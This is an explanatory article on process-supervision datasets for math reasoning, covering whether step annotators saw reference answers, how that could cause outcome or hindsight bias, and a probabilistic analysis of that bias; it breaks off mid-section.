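# Showing annotators the final answer when they label reasoning steps

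## What is a step label, and what can the annotator know about the answer?

Language models usually solve a mathematics problem by writing out a series of steps, called a chain of thought, before stating a result. A developer who wants to check the steps as well as the result can pay people, called annotators, to judge whether each step is correct, incorrect or neutral. Each judgement is a step label. For several datasets, including OpenAI's PRM800K, annotators could see the correct final answer while they labelled. Knowing the answer may help them, but it may also change their labels in ways that have little to do with the steps.

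### What the labels record

Definitions of a bad step differ across annotator instructions. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) used three labels: positive for a step that was correct and reasonable, neutral for one that was ambiguous (for instance, technically valid but a poor suggestion), and negative for one that was incorrect or unreasonable. "Unreasonable" is broader than "false", so it leaves more to the annotator's judgment.

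Many protocols don't ask for a label on every step. A first-error label identifies only the earliest incorrect step, or records that there is none. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a collection of 3,400 labelled solutions for testing whether models can find errors, uses first-error labels because it can be hard to say whether the steps after an error are correct. For example, if a step concludes that x = 2 when x is really 3, the later steps may follow every rule of algebra and still work with the wrong number.

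Even which step counts as the first error depends on the definition. At DeepMind, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, asked for the first "major mistake", meaning a step that expresses incorrect information or one that the solver would have to undo to reach the correct solution. Under this definition, a step can be a major mistake even if everything it says is true. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, a study of physics problems, used a stricter test: the earliest numbered step that asserts something false, even if the solution repairs the mistake later. They did not count an omitted derivation alone as an error, whereas Zheng and colleagues did count a missing justification if the solution's validity depended on it. The same step could therefore pass under one set of instructions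 and fail under another.

Annotators also disagree when they are given the same instructions. In a pilot by Yeadon and colleagues, six annotators labelled 18 solutions independently. Pairs of annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was correct and 86% of the time on whether the solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on the exact step where the first error occurred. Allowing a difference of one step raised agreement on the location to 64%. With this much room for judgement, something outside the step could plausibly affect the label sometimes.

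Step labels are mainly used as an answer key in tests like ProcessBench and as training data for process reward models (PRMs), which score each step of a solution. An outcome reward model (ORM) instead learns from whether the final answer is correct. Software can check final answers in bulk, so an ORM needs no human annotators where the answers are easy to compare, while a PRM needs a judgement on every step. Either model can pick the best of many candidate solutions or supply the reward when developers train another model. Step-level rewards are not the norm, however. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) notes that prominent published recipes for training reasoning models, such as those for DeepSeek-R1-Zero and Kimi K1.5, reward mainly the outcome.

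### What an annotator may know

"Knowing the answer" can mean several things. At one extreme, the annotator knows nothing about the result. This requires hiding the end of the solution, since the last line shows what the solver concluded. Yeadon and colleagues tried this with language models in place of human annotators, showing the judging model the solution one step at a time and hiding everything that followed.

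An annotator who reads the whole solution sees its final answer. This answer can be informative even if the annotator isn't told whether it is correct. For example, if a problem asks what fraction of a group of marbles is red and the solution ends with 7/5, the annotator can tell without an answer key that the solution is wrong.

The reference answer is the final answer held to be correct, without the working that leads to it. It tells annotators what the solver should reach, but they can use it to check at once whether the solution got there only if they also see the solution's final answer. It also matters whether the reference answer is presented as correct. Yeadon and colleagues gave their judging models the same reference answer as an unverified proposal in one condition and as known to be correct in another. The definition says "held to be correct" because answer keys contain mistakes.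 The same researchers closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions, and judged the supplied answer wrong or physically defective in 16.

A reference solution is a full worked solution accepted as correct. It shows one particular way to reach the answer and normally includes the reference answer itself. Uesato and colleagues gave their annotators such solutions, and at first also asked them to rewrite the mistaken steps. Some of the rewritten steps stayed too close to the reference solution even where the model had begun a different, valid approach. A bare answer can't cause this problem in the same form, because an answer such as 1/4 doesn't indicate which method to use.

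Finally, an annotator may know roughly how common wrong answers are in a batch without knowing whether a particular solution's answer is wrong. If a project deliberately collects solutions with wrong answers, as OpenAI's did for most of PRM800K, annotators who are told this or notice it will expect an error before they read the next solution.

An annotator can have several of these kinds of knowledge at once. They might have the reference answer and a sense that most of the batch is wrong, or a reference solution beside a model solution whose last lines are hidden. The term "answer-blind" therefore means only that a judge has not received the reference answer. An answer-blind annotator can still see the solution's own conclusion and, on an easy problem, can work out the correct one. Answer-blindness is mostly a matter of degree, and it is more complete on problems the annotator could not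 solve unaided.

### One problem, four solutions

Whether the final answer is right and whether the reasoning is sound are separate questions. Yeadon and colleagues had annotators answer them separately for each solution, which gives four possible combinations. Writing 16/64 in lowest terms, where the reference answer is 1/4, can illustrate all four.

| | Sound reasoning | Unsound reasoning |
|---|---|---|
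| Right answer | (1) 16 divides both 16 and 64. (2) 16 ÷ 16 = 1 and 64 ÷ 16 = 4, which gives 1/4. (3) Answer: 1/4. No error. | (1) There is a 6 above the line and a 6 below it. (2) Cancel the sixes, which leaves 1/4. (3) Answer: 1/4. First error: step 2. |
| Wrong answer | (1) 16 divides both 16 and 64. (2) 16 ÷ 16 = 1 and 64 ÷ 16 = 4, which gives 1/4. (3) Answer: 1/7. The derivation is sound; the last line miscopies its result. | (1) 8 divides both 16 and 64. (2) 16 ÷ 8 = 2 and 64 ÷ 8 = 6, which gives 2/6. (3) Answer: 1/3. First error: step 2. |

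The solution that cancels the sixes is a flawed right-answer solution, meaning that it reaches the correct final answer but contains at least one incorrect step. Striking out matching digits is not a valid operation on fractions. It happens to give the correct answer for 16/64, so the final answer does not reveal the error, but for 36/64 it gives 3/4 instead of 9/16. The two solutions in the bottom row are wrong-answer solutions, meaning that their final answers differ from the reference answer.

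The copying slip's place in the table depends on whether the last line counts as a step. Uesato and colleagues counted it, so under their rule the first-error label falls on step 3 and a sound solution cannot have a wrong answer. Zheng and colleagues found that annotators judged a wrong-answer solution free of error in fewer than 1% of cases, which they discarded. The rules of Yeadon and colleagues allowed for a wrong answer without a clearly locatable error, but none of their 237 solutions ended up with that combination. A mistake in the answer key can also put a solution in the cell for sound steps and a wrong answer. If the reference answer for 16/64 were misprinted as 1/6, the flawless solution at the top left would count as a wrong-answer solution.

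Solutions with a correct final answer often contain an incorrect step when the problems are harder. Zheng and colleagues took solutions to four sets of problems from twelve open models available in 2024. Among solutions with a correct final answer, annotators found an incorrect step in 3.5% for grade-school problems, 18.8% for problems from the MATH competition dataset, and 32.2% and 51.8% for the two Olympiad-level sets. Uesato and colleagues reproduce one such solution, to a problem about a class with 30 boys, three times as many girls, and a tenth as many nongendered children as boys. The model divides 30 by 10, gets 3, and calls the result boys. It repeats several times that there are 3 boys, then abruptly multiplies 3 by 30 to get 90 girls and arrives at the correct total of 123 children.

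All of those figures rest on human judgement. Puduppully and colleagues avoided it by using artificial word problems, in which software can verify every quantity a step uses. They trained small models on valid solutions only. On the hardest problems, which were longer than any in the training data, 31.6% of the correct answers came with invalid working. More than half of these invalid solutions passed every check of form and arithmetic and failed only because a step used the wrong quantities. For instance, a step might add the number of manatees instead of the number of salivary glands, without changing the result because both happened to be 21. This resembles cancelling the sixes. The models were tiny by current standards and the problems were artificial, so the percentage itself does not carry over to the systems people use.

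Flaws also differ in seriousness. Of Yeadon and colleagues' 154 solutions with a correct answer, 24 contained an error. In eight, the error was in an exploratory branch or the solution corrected it before the end. Seven had errors in supplementary claims, and seven had calculation slips that did not affect the requested result. Only two lacked a valid argument for their answer. An annotator who overlooks a false aside has still missed an error under a strict rule, but that error is less serious than the cancelled sixes.

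### How knowledge of the answer could bias a label

Psychologists distinguish two biases that might matter here, and have studied both in experiments on other tasks. Outcome bias means giving a result too much weight when judging the quality of the decision or argument that led to it. Some weight is justified, because a result is evidence of that quality. An annotator who sees that a solution ended in 1/3 has good reason to look for a mistake, and looking for one is not bias.

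Outcome bias occurs when an annotator judges a step by the final answer instead of by the reasoning in the step. An annotator with 1/4 on the screen reads "cancel the sixes, which leaves 1/4", sees the expected number, and labels the step correct, even though producing 1/4 doesn't make the operation valid. Outcome bias can also lead annotators to reject valid steps. In the solution with the copying slip, dividing by 16 is the right thing to do, but an annotator who knows that 1/7 is wrong might mark that step down along with everything else.

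Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate how foreseeable a result was after learning it. The solution that ends in 1/3 opens by observing that 8 divides both numbers, which is true and useful, although dividing by 16 would have simplified the fraction fully in one step. An answer-blind annotator who stopped reading there would have no reason to expect a mistake. One who knows the final answer is wrong may feel that the mistake was foreseeable once the solver chose 8, and label the step unreasonable. Under the definition that Lightman and colleagues used, a true statement would then get a negative label. Hindsight might also make an annotator more lenient. If a solution goes from 16/64 straight to 1/4 without working, the step looks obvious to an annotator who already knows the answer, and they may decide that it needed no justification.

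Hindsight bias and outcome bias can occur separately. Hindsight bias distorts a belief about what one could have predicted, while outcome bias distorts a judgment of quality. An annotator might admit that nobody could have foreseen the slip in 64 ÷ 8 and still think less of the step before it. In practice the two biases probably often occur together, since a failure that seems foreseeable also seems to be the solver's fault, and a step label alone doesn't show which bias affected it.

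This suggests two hypotheses. The first is that annotators who know the final answer is right will overlook more incorrect steps than answer-blind annotators reading the same solutions. A test would compare the two groups' recall, the share of flawed solutions they flag, on solutions that contain an error but reach the right answer. The second is that annotators who know the final answer is wrong will reject more correct steps or mark the first error too early. Recall is a poor measure of this effect because nearly every wrong-answer solution contains an error, so annotators who flag more of them may simply be more accurate. A test has to look at which steps the annotators reject.

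Showing the answer may also improve the labels. An annotator who misremembers 64 ÷ 16 as 6 would reject the flawless solution at the top left of the table, but seeing the reference answer might prevent that mistake.

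## What were annotators shown in PRM800K and other step-labelled datasets?

OpenAI showed the people who labelled PRM800K the correct final answer to each problem because, Lightman and colleagues write, it can sometimes help annotators resolve their own misunderstandings. They withheld the reference solutions, which the MATH dataset of competition problems supplies for every problem, because they did not want to bias annotators towards one particular path. DeepMind did give its annotators a full reference solution, as did the Qwen team at Alibaba for ProcessBench, after hearing that its annotators hesitated without one.

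### The answer on the screen

Lightman and colleagues reproduce a screenshot of the labelling interface that shows the answer, 14, in brackets at the end of the problem text. The problem asks for the numerator of a fraction that is equivalent to 2/5 and has a denominator 7 less than 3 times the numerator. Below it, the model calls the numerator x, writes the denominator as 3x − 7, sets the fraction equal to 2/5 and gets to 5x = 6x − 14, with rating buttons next to each line. One more subtraction gives x = 14, so an annotator who has read this far can use the answer as a quick check on all the lines above. Annotators presumably read the answer before they rated anything, because it appears with the problem.

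Lightman and colleagues report no comparison between labels made with and without the final answer, or with and without a reference solution, so they did not test either of their reasons. The worry about reference solutions had some support, since Uesato and colleagues had already seen annotators' rewritten steps stay too close to the reference. The claim that seeing the answer helps rests on Lightman and colleagues' own judgement.

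### The rules for rating a step

Lightman and colleagues define the three labels twice, and the definitions don't match. In their main text, the neutral label is for ambiguous steps. In the appendix, a neutral step is correct, reasonable, appropriate in context and easy to verify, but doesn't make progress towards the solution. A positive step meets the same conditions and does make progress, and every other step is negative. Annotators seem to have used the appendix's definitions. In OpenAI's instructions for the second phase of the project, the labels are called Great, Okay and Bad, and an Okay step is reasonable and correct but redundant or stalling.

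OpenAI also asked annotators to verify each step in about 30 seconds, and to mark it Bad if they would need pencil and paper, because it considered such a step insufficiently explained. Under this rule, a true step can be labelled the "first error" in a solution. Seeing the reference answer can also affect these labels, since an unexplained step, like the jump from 16/64 to 1/4, can seem easy to verify to someone who already knows its result.

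Another rule works against hindsight bias. Annotators could give the top label to a step that a smart person might reasonably try, even if it led in the wrong direction, as long as this was not immediately obvious. OpenAI wanted the model to learn to recover from failed attempts. The rule is sensible, but it may be hard to follow for annotators who know how the attempt ends. They have to estimate what would have been obvious to someone who didn't know, and hindsight bias distorts such estimates.

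The instructions also cover the final answer directly. If a step contained one, the answer had to be correct and had to follow clearly from the reasoning before it, and OpenAI told annotators not to select steps with incorrect final answers. Reaching the right result was not enough. One worked example concerns the equation x² + x = 0:

1. The model rewrites the equation as x(x + 1) = 0, which is Great.
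2. It observes that if x is not 0, dividing by x gives x + 1 = 0. This is Great, or perhaps Okay, because nothing false has appeared but the case x = 0 is still open.
3. It answers x = −1, which is Bad, because it never returned to that case.

OpenAI adds a version in which the task is to prove that the solutions are whole numbers. If the model checks only −1 and declares the proof finished, its last line is Bad, although the statement is true. If it adds that 0 is also a whole number, the whole solution is Great. OpenAI uses this example to warn annotators against passing an incomplete argument because its conclusion is right, which is the mistake outcome bias would encourage. Under these rules, a wrong final answer is always Bad, and a right one still needs the reasoning to support it.

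Annotators could also mark a step as Unsure, give up on a solution, or report the problem as broken. The last option matters if the reference answer is wrong, because an annotator who finds no error in a solution that contradicts it can report the problem instead of searching for an error that isn't there.

### Which solutions reached the annotators

OpenAI collected the labels in two phases, with a different task for annotators in each. Phase 1 produced about 40,000 labels, roughly 5% of the dataset. At each step, annotators rated several alternatives from the generator, the model that wrote the solutions. The solution then continued from a randomly chosen positive step, or from a neutral one if none was positive. If every alternative was negative, annotators could write their own. Lightman and colleagues report that 85.1% of phase 1 solutions ended correctly. This percentage is a poor measure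 of the generator's ability, because each solution could only continue through steps that a person had accepted or written.

The method was slow because some solutions had long runs of neutral steps that were reasonable but made no progress, and annotators spent much of their time on repetitive alternatives. For phase 2, OpenAI had the generator write whole solutions in advance. Annotators rated the steps in order and stopped at the first one they rated negative.

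Lightman and colleagues had two reasons for stopping at the first mistake. It kept the comparison between process and outcome supervision simple, because both reveal that a wrong solution contains a mistake and process supervision adds only the location of the first one. It also kept the human effort comparable, because in a field without easily checked final answers, checking whether a solution is correct already means looking for its first mistake.

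OpenAI selected the phase 2 solutions in ten rounds, which it called generations. In each round, the generator wrote many solutions per problem, the best PRM so far scored them, and annotators received the highest-scoring solutions among those with a wrong final answer. Lightman and colleagues call these "convincing wrong-answer solutions". They reasoned that labelling solutions with obvious errors would do little to improve the PRM, while a high score for a wrong-answer solution meant that the PRM had scored at least one step wrongly. After each round, they retrained the PRM on the new labels and used it to choose the next batch.

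As a result, only 13.2% of phase 2 solutions ended correctly. Some of these were correct solutions that the researchers had added by hand, and others had correct answers that the automatic grader had wrongly rejected. The percentage probably counts only solutions that annotators followed all the way to a correct conclusion, which would exclude a flawed solution with the right answer if the annotator stopped partway through. Most phase 2 steps were still correct (74.1%, against 58.6% in phase 1), since a convincing wrong solution usually has several good steps before the bad one.

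Lightman and colleagues don't mention whether they told annotators about this selection. Someone who rated hundreds of these solutions could hardly have missed it.

To check quality, researchers marked in advance which steps of certain solutions an annotator could reasonably call incorrect. OpenAI had annotators rate 30 of these solutions before phase 2 and admitted only those who agreed with the researchers at least 75% of the time. It also mixed 10 to 20 test problems into each later generation, removed annotators whose quality fell too low, and wrote teaching material about common mistakes. These checks can catch carelessness and misread instructions, but they can catch outcome bias only if the researchers' own labels were free of it. Lightman and colleagues don't state whether the researchers could see the final answer when they labelled the steps.

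OpenAI collected 1,085,590 step labels on 101,599 solutions. About 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions remained after it excluded the quality checks and the steps that annotators could not complete.

### Did annotators see how the solution ended?

Annotators with the reference answer can tell that a solution failed only if they can also see how it ends. What they could infer about the early steps therefore depends on whether they could see the rest of the solution while rating those steps.

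In phase 1, annotators can't have seen the ending of a solution, because the model had not written it yet. In phase 2, the model had finished the solution before the annotator began, but Lightman and colleagues don't state whether the interface displayed the ending. Annotators stopped at the first negative step, which they could have done whether the interface revealed one step at a time or displayed everything from the start. The published data doesn't settle the question either. Each phase 2 record includes the model's complete solution and final answer, but this doesn't prove that annotators saw them, since the record format also has a field for the reference solution, which annotators did not receive.

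So it is unknown whether most of PRM800K's labels came from annotators who knew that the solution they were labelling ended in a wrong answer, or from annotators who could only suspect it. Annotators who suspected it would usually have been right.

### One labelled solution from PRM800K

In an example record that OpenAI published, the problem is to find the greatest common factor of 20! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 20) and 200,000. The prime factorisation of 200,000 is 2⁶ · 5⁵. 20! contains the factor 5 only four times, once each from 5, 10, 15 and 20, and the factor 2 more than six times. The greatest common factor is therefore 2⁶ · 5⁴, or 40,000, which is the reference answer.

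The model's solution has 16 steps and ends with the answer 320,000. The first step restates the task, and the annotator rated it 0, or neutral, because it is not wrong but makes no progress. The second step, which proposes to factor both numbers into primes and compare them, also got a 0. The third step states that 200,000 = 2⁵ · 10⁴ = 2⁹ · 5⁴, which is false because 2⁵ · 10⁴ is 320,000. The annotator rated this step −1, and the record ends with a note that they had found an error.

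The other 13 steps of the original solution have no labels, but most of them are sound. The model factors 20! correctly and states correctly that one should take the lowest power of each shared prime. It uses 2⁹ · 5⁴ in place of the true factorisation, so this procedure gives 320,000. That is the greatest common factor of 20! and 320,000, so after the third step the model made no mistakes in solving a slightly different problem.

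The annotator also rated four alternative versions of the third step. One repeated the false factorisation and got −1. The other three suggested using a factor tree or stated a fact about factorials, and each got 0. The whole task took a little over four and a half minutes.

An annotator who hadn't seen the reference answer should have given the same label here. Anyone can reject the third step by multiplying 32 by 10,000, and anyone who saw the ending could tell it was wrong, because 320,000 is larger than 200,000 and so cannot divide it. The record contains the ratings and the time taken, but not what the annotator looked at or relied on, so we can't tell from records like this how often the answer changed a label in less clear-cut cases.

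The example also shows that a "convincing" solution could have a low PRM score. This one scored about 0.011, meaning that the PRM estimated a roughly 1% probability that every step was correct. OpenAI chose solutions by rank, sometimes within each problem, and a solution can rank high among the wrong answers to one problem even when its score is low.

### DeepMind's annotators had the full solution

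Uesato and colleagues showed their annotators more than OpenAI later did. The problems came from GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school word problems, and annotators saw each one with the dataset's worked solution and the model's complete solution. They could therefore tell from the start whether the model had reached the right answer. Uesato and colleagues give no reason for including the worked solution when they describe the procedure.

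Their definition of a major mistake includes steps that the solver would have to undo, so a reference like the worked solution is useful. To identify such steps, an annotator needs an idea of what correct solutions look like and has to judge whether the solver can still reach one. Most adults could do this unaided on an easy problem. If they rely on the worked solution instead, they may mistake a valid but unfamiliar approach for one that can't succeed.

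This rule is nearly the opposite of OpenAI's. Suppose a solver tries a reasonable approach, finds that it fails and has to start again. The failed attempt is a major mistake under DeepMind's definition, because the solver had to undo it, but it can be labelled Great under OpenAI's instructions. Labels from the two datasets therefore don't mean quite the same thing, regardless of what the annotators knew.

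DeepMind's annotators marked at most one step in each solution. Uesato and colleagues then counted every step before the mark as correct, and the marked step and everything after it as incorrect. The training set's 9,856 step labels come from judgements of only 1,560 solutions to 530 problems. To focus on harder problems, the researchers kept only those for which the model's most common answer was wrong, and collected three solutions to each. These solutions still included both right and wrong final answers. A separate evaluation used only solutions with right answers, 200 for each of ten models, to estimate how often such solutions contain a wrong step.

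Uesato and colleagues accepted 21 of 91 candidates as annotators. To qualify, candidates had to correctly mark at least three of four solutions on which three of the researchers had all agreed. The researchers collected duplicate labels for 20% of the training problems. They dropped four annotators who agreed with their partners less than 75% of the time, which removed 21% of the training data. The remaining annotators agreed on the first mistake 92% of the time. The researchers note that this figure is slightly too high because they used the same duplicates to decide whom to drop.

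On the right-answer solutions in the evaluation, two annotators agreed 87% of the time on whether the whole solution was correct. That sounds similar, but the researchers also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa was 0.915 for the training labels and only 0.34 for the evaluation. Observed agreement in the evaluation was 0.87, which implies chance agreement of about 0.80. Chance agreement was this high because annotators passed most of these solutions, so two people giving verdicts at random in the same proportions would agree about 80% of the time. Uesato and colleagues attribute the difference in kappa to the solutions. They write that a wrong-answer solution often has a fairly clear-cut mistake, while it can be a subtler question whether a right-answer solution contains one.

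The researchers reviewed five randomly chosen solutions that reached the right answer but that annotators had marked as flawed. They would have passed one, in which the arithmetic was fine and the annotator had objected to a blank line before the final answer.

### ProcessBench added reference solutions after complaints

Most ProcessBench problems are much harder, and 2,000 of its solutions come from the two Olympiad-level sets. Zheng and colleagues hired experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics and required them to pass an examination and a tutorial. The annotators still reported being quite hesitant when they were unsure of the correct approach, which affected their speed and the quality of their labels. Zheng and colleagues therefore gave them the reference answers and solutions from the original datasets, but explicitly instructed them to still verify the model's solution step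 by step.

Annotators apparently worked both with and without a worked solution, so the project could have produced a valuable comparison. However, Zheng and colleagues don't report speed or quality before and after the change, or say whether they kept any labels from before it. The remaining evidence is testimony from experts that a worked solution made the job easier. This is credible evidence that annotators want the reference, but it doesn't establish whether their labels became more accurate or more uniform.

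The reference probably also matters most on these problems. An expert can check a grade-school solution without one, but on an Olympiad problem they can't solve, the worked solution may be their main evidence for whether an unusual step is valid.

The annotators saw equal numbers of right and wrong answers, 200 of each for GSM8K and 500 of each for the three harder sets. Before this, a language model regrouped the text of each solution into steps of similar size, and the researchers removed solutions whose final answer changed as a result.

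Three experts labelled each solution. If they disagreed, Zheng and colleagues added a fourth and, if needed, a fifth, and discarded the solution if no three gave the same label. They discarded about 30% of solutions. Among the Olympiad-level solutions they kept from the Omni-MATH dataset, the first three experts had all agreed on 80.1% of those labelled correct, but on only 47.8% of those labelled as containing an error. Some of this gap is expected, because annotators who find an error must also name the same step to count as agreeing. The researchers acknowledge that discarding disputed solutions may have removed especially hard problems.

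Another filter depends directly on the final answer. Zheng and colleagues discarded the rare solutions that had a wrong answer but no labelled error, most of them to Olympiad-level problems. Presumably they reasoned that correct steps should lead to a correct answer, so the annotators must have missed something, or the answer key or the comparison with it must be wrong. They kept solutions that had a right answer and a labelled error, however doubtful the error, so the final answer was only ever a reason to reject a label of "no error".

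The earlier projects reach a similar result in other ways. DeepMind counts the final answer as a step, and OpenAI requires a wrong final answer to be labelled Bad. The reference answer therefore affects the labels through these rules as well as through what annotators saw, and hiding it from annotators would have removed only the second effect.

### LSR-Ben and other recent benchmarks

*LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,595 solutions by 15 language models to scientific and logical problems, ranging from chemistry and biology to deduction and analogy. Annotators had bachelor's degrees and had passed an assessment and training. For the science problems, their degrees were in the relevant subject. Three annotators looked for the first incorrect step in each solution, named the type of error and wrote down its cause.

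Sun and colleagues describe the labelling procedure at length but don't state whether annotators saw the reference answer or a reference solution. When problems were difficult, annotators who felt they knew too little about the subject could skip labelling a solution, whereas ProcessBench's experts received more material.

LSR-Ben also showed annotators their colleagues' conclusions, which the other three projects don't mention doing. When the three annotators did not fully agree, each received the others' labels and stated causes, and could accept them or argue against them. If they still disagreed, each read the replies and decided whether to change their label. Sun and colleagues discarded a solution if all three labels still differed after this second round.

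All three annotators agreed on 76.4% of the final dataset, and two of the three agreed on the rest. Sun and colleagues attribute the high rate of full agreement to the discussion procedure, so the figure seems to include cases where annotators were persuaded by their colleagues. It is not comparable with the agreement figures for ProcessBench. Discussion can correct an oversight, but it could also spread one annotator's knowledge or mistaken belief about the answer to the other two.

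The researchers used the reference answers, whether or not the annotators saw them. Before labelling, a language model checked each final answer, and the researchers chose solutions with both right and wrong answers to balance sound and flawed solutions. After labelling, they discarded wrong-answer solutions in which annotators had found no error, as ProcessBench did. This filter and unresolved disagreements together removed about 15% of the solutions. The researchers don't report how many the filter alone removed.

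In some other recent benchmarks, people have a different task. According to Sun and colleagues, PRMBench (2025) has language models write errors of chosen types into solutions, and people then check that each error is of the intended type. These annotators know what kind of mistake to expect, which could guide their judgement at least as strongly as a reference answer. Socratic-PRMBench (2025) combines human checks with checks by language models. MathCheck uses a language model to label steps, so the question of what to show human annotators does not arise. Practice may differ in other datasets with step labels.

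The table compares the four human-labelled projects and lists PRM800K's two phases separately. "Not stated" means that the information is not in the researchers' papers.

| | PRM800K, phase 1 | PRM800K, phase 2 | DeepMind's GSM8K labels | ProcessBench | LSR-Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference answer shown | Yes | Yes | Yes, within the reference solution | Yes | Not stated |
| Reference solution shown | No | No | Yes | Yes, after annotators reported difficulty | Not stated |
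| Reason given for the choice | Answer can clear up misunderstandings; solution might favour one path | Same as phase 1 | Not stated | Annotators hesitated without it | Not stated |
| Solution's own ending visible during early steps | No, not yet written | Not stated | Yes, complete solution presented | Implied, not stated outright | Not stated |
| What annotators marked | Each alternative step: positive, neutral or negative | Each step up to the first negative one | First major mistake | First error | First error, with its type and cause |
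| Final answers in the batch | Solutions built during labelling; 85.1% ended correctly | Mostly wrong; 13.2% ended correctly | Mixed for training, all right for evaluation | Half right, half wrong | Mixed, to balance sound and flawed solutions |
| Annotators told about this mix | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Wrong answer but no earlier error found | Not stated | Final step is negative | Final step is incorrect | Discarded | Discarded |

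## When is the final answer fair evidence about a step?

Annotators usually have to judge whether a solution contains a mistake and, if so, which step it is in. The reference answer can be strong evidence about whether there is a mistake, but it is weak evidence about which step contains it.

### The case for showing the answer

The reference answer can expose an annotator's own mistake, such as misremembering 64 ÷ 16 as 6. OpenAI gave a similar reason for showing answers to PRM800K's annotators. At best, the answer prompts annotators to recheck the step, and the label still depends on what they find there.

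When a solution's final answer is wrong, an annotator who sees the reference answer knows that the solution contains an error. Valid steps that start from a correct reading of the problem can't lead to a false result, so at least one line must be incorrect, even if it is only the last one. An annotator who found no error on the first reading knows to read the solution again, while one who can't see the reference answer might move on.

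Of the 237 physics solutions that Yeadon and colleagues collected, 107 contained an error, and 83 of these had a wrong final answer. Someone who only compared the final answers with the key would catch 78% of the flawed solutions and reject no sound ones.

The answer can also save time, especially on hard problems, because annotators don't need to solve the problem themselves before they judge someone else's attempt. But labelling may also be faster because annotators read less carefully once they see that the attempt reached the right answer, in which case the project loses the checking it is paying for.

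### The case against

Whether a step is valid depends on the problem, the steps before it and the rules of mathematics, not on anything later in the solution. Cancelling the sixes gives the right answer for 16/64 (1/4) and the wrong one for 36/64 (3/4), but it is invalid in both. An annotator who accepts it in the first and rejects it in the second is labelling the answer instead of the step.

*Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) makes a more general version of this argument about decisions. It distinguishes information that only the decision maker has, that only the judge has, and that both have. Suppose a surgeon operates and the patient dies. A judge who doesn't know what the surgeon knew can reasonably treat the death as a sign that the risk was high and the surgeon should have seen it. But the death is no evidence about the quality of the decision if the judge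 knows everything the surgeon knew, including the odds of survival.

Baron and Hershey allow one other legitimate use of outcomes, revising beliefs about the odds over a series of similar decisions. For example, someone who draws cards from an unknown deck learns something about its proportion of red cards. This use doesn't apply to a single decision. They count an effect of the outcome as a bias only when the outcome is irrelevant to the true quality of the decision.

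Like the fully informed judge, annotators have in front of them everything that determines whether a step is valid, but they can't always check it. If they could, the final answer should make no difference. An annotator who can't tell whether an unfamiliar inequality in an Olympiad solution holds can get information from the final answer that they couldn't get from the step. The weight the answer deserves therefore depends on how well the annotator can check the step without it. It deserves almost none for 16 ÷ 16 = 1 but might deserve a lot for the inequality.

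A good surgical decision can turn out badly through bad luck, but a valid derivation can't lead to a wrong answer. A wrong answer is therefore much stronger evidence of a mistake than a patient's death is. A right answer is weaker evidence of sound reasoning, because bad reasoning can reach it by luck, just as a reckless operation can succeed by luck.

Psychologists have also disagreed about whether judging decisions by their outcomes is a bias. Hershey and Baron (1992), in *Judgment by outcomes*, criticised research on the subject for failing to establish that it is, according to a published reply by Lipshitz (1995), also titled *Judgment by Outcomes*. Lipshitz objected that their criticism relied on a probabilistic version of affirming the consequent, which is the fallacy of reasoning that because rain makes the street wet and the street is wet, it must have rained. The probabilistic version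 is presumably that bad decisions tend to have bad outcomes, so a decision with a bad outcome was probably bad.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because bad decisions might be rare, or bad outcomes might also be common after good decisions. But if bad outcomes are more common after bad decisions than after good ones, a bad outcome does make it more likely that the decision was bad. How much more likely depends on those two rates and on how common bad decisions are. Lipshitz also argued that researchers can study how people judge decisions by their outcomes without settling whether doing so is a bias. This seems right for step labels, since one can measure how much showing the answer changes the labels before deciding whether the change is a mistake.

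### Working out the probabilities

Of the 237 physics solutions, 130 had a right answer and sound reasoning, 24 had a right answer and an error, and 83 had a wrong answer and an error. If an annotator receives one of these solutions at random, the chance that it contains an error is 107/237, or 45%. Learning that the answer is right lowers that chance to 24/154, or 16%, and learning that it is wrong raises it to 100%.

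Now suppose the annotator notices something suspicious, such as a factor of 2 that disappears between two lines without explanation. Suppose also that a detail like this is three times as likely to appear in a flawed solution as in a sound one. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, then gives:

odds of an error after noticing the detail = odds before × 3

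For an answer-blind annotator, the odds of an error start at 107 to 130. Multiplying by three gives 321 to 130, a probability of 71%. For an annotator who knows the answer is right, the odds start at 24 to 130 and rise to 72 to 130, a probability of 36%. Both annotators noticed the same detail and reasoned correctly about it, but only the answer-blind one should think an error is more likely than not.

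This calculation assumes that, among solutions with right answers, the suspicious detail is still three times as likely in a flawed solution as in a sound one. That may not be true. Mistakes in right-answer solutions can be subtler, as Uesato and colleagues noted, and most of the 24 in the physics set did not undermine the answer. If the detail were only twice as likely in a flawed right-answer solution, the probability would be 27% instead of 36%. Other details could be more informative when the answer is right. Annotators don't need this calculation when they can see the error directly, as when a solver strikes out matching digits.

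The starting figures are also uncertain. Yeadon and colleagues could see the reference answers when they labeled the solutions, and they acknowledge that this could have made subtle errors in right-answer solutions easier to miss. If everyone overlooked an error in 12 of the 130 apparently sound solutions, the chance of an error given a right answer would be 23% instead of 16%. This bias may therefore have affected the figure that annotators would need to avoid it. The lead author also had to settle the label for 16 of the 24 flawed right-answer solutions.

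The 100% figure depends on a correct answer key. Yeadon and colleagues corrected the original key for 14 of the 79 questions. With the uncorrected key, sound solutions to those questions would have appeared to have wrong answers. If the sound solutions were spread evenly over the questions, about 23 of them would have disagreed with the key. Only about 79% of the solutions that disagreed with the key would then have contained an error, assuming that no incorrect answer happened to match a faulty key.

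### Which of ten steps is wrong?

Suppose a solution has ten steps and a wrong answer. (Ten is not an unusual length, since the wrong-answer physics solutions had a median of 12.5 steps.) For simplicity, assume that exactly one step is incorrect and that it is equally likely to be any of them. Before reading the steps, the annotator should give each one a 10% chance of being incorrect.

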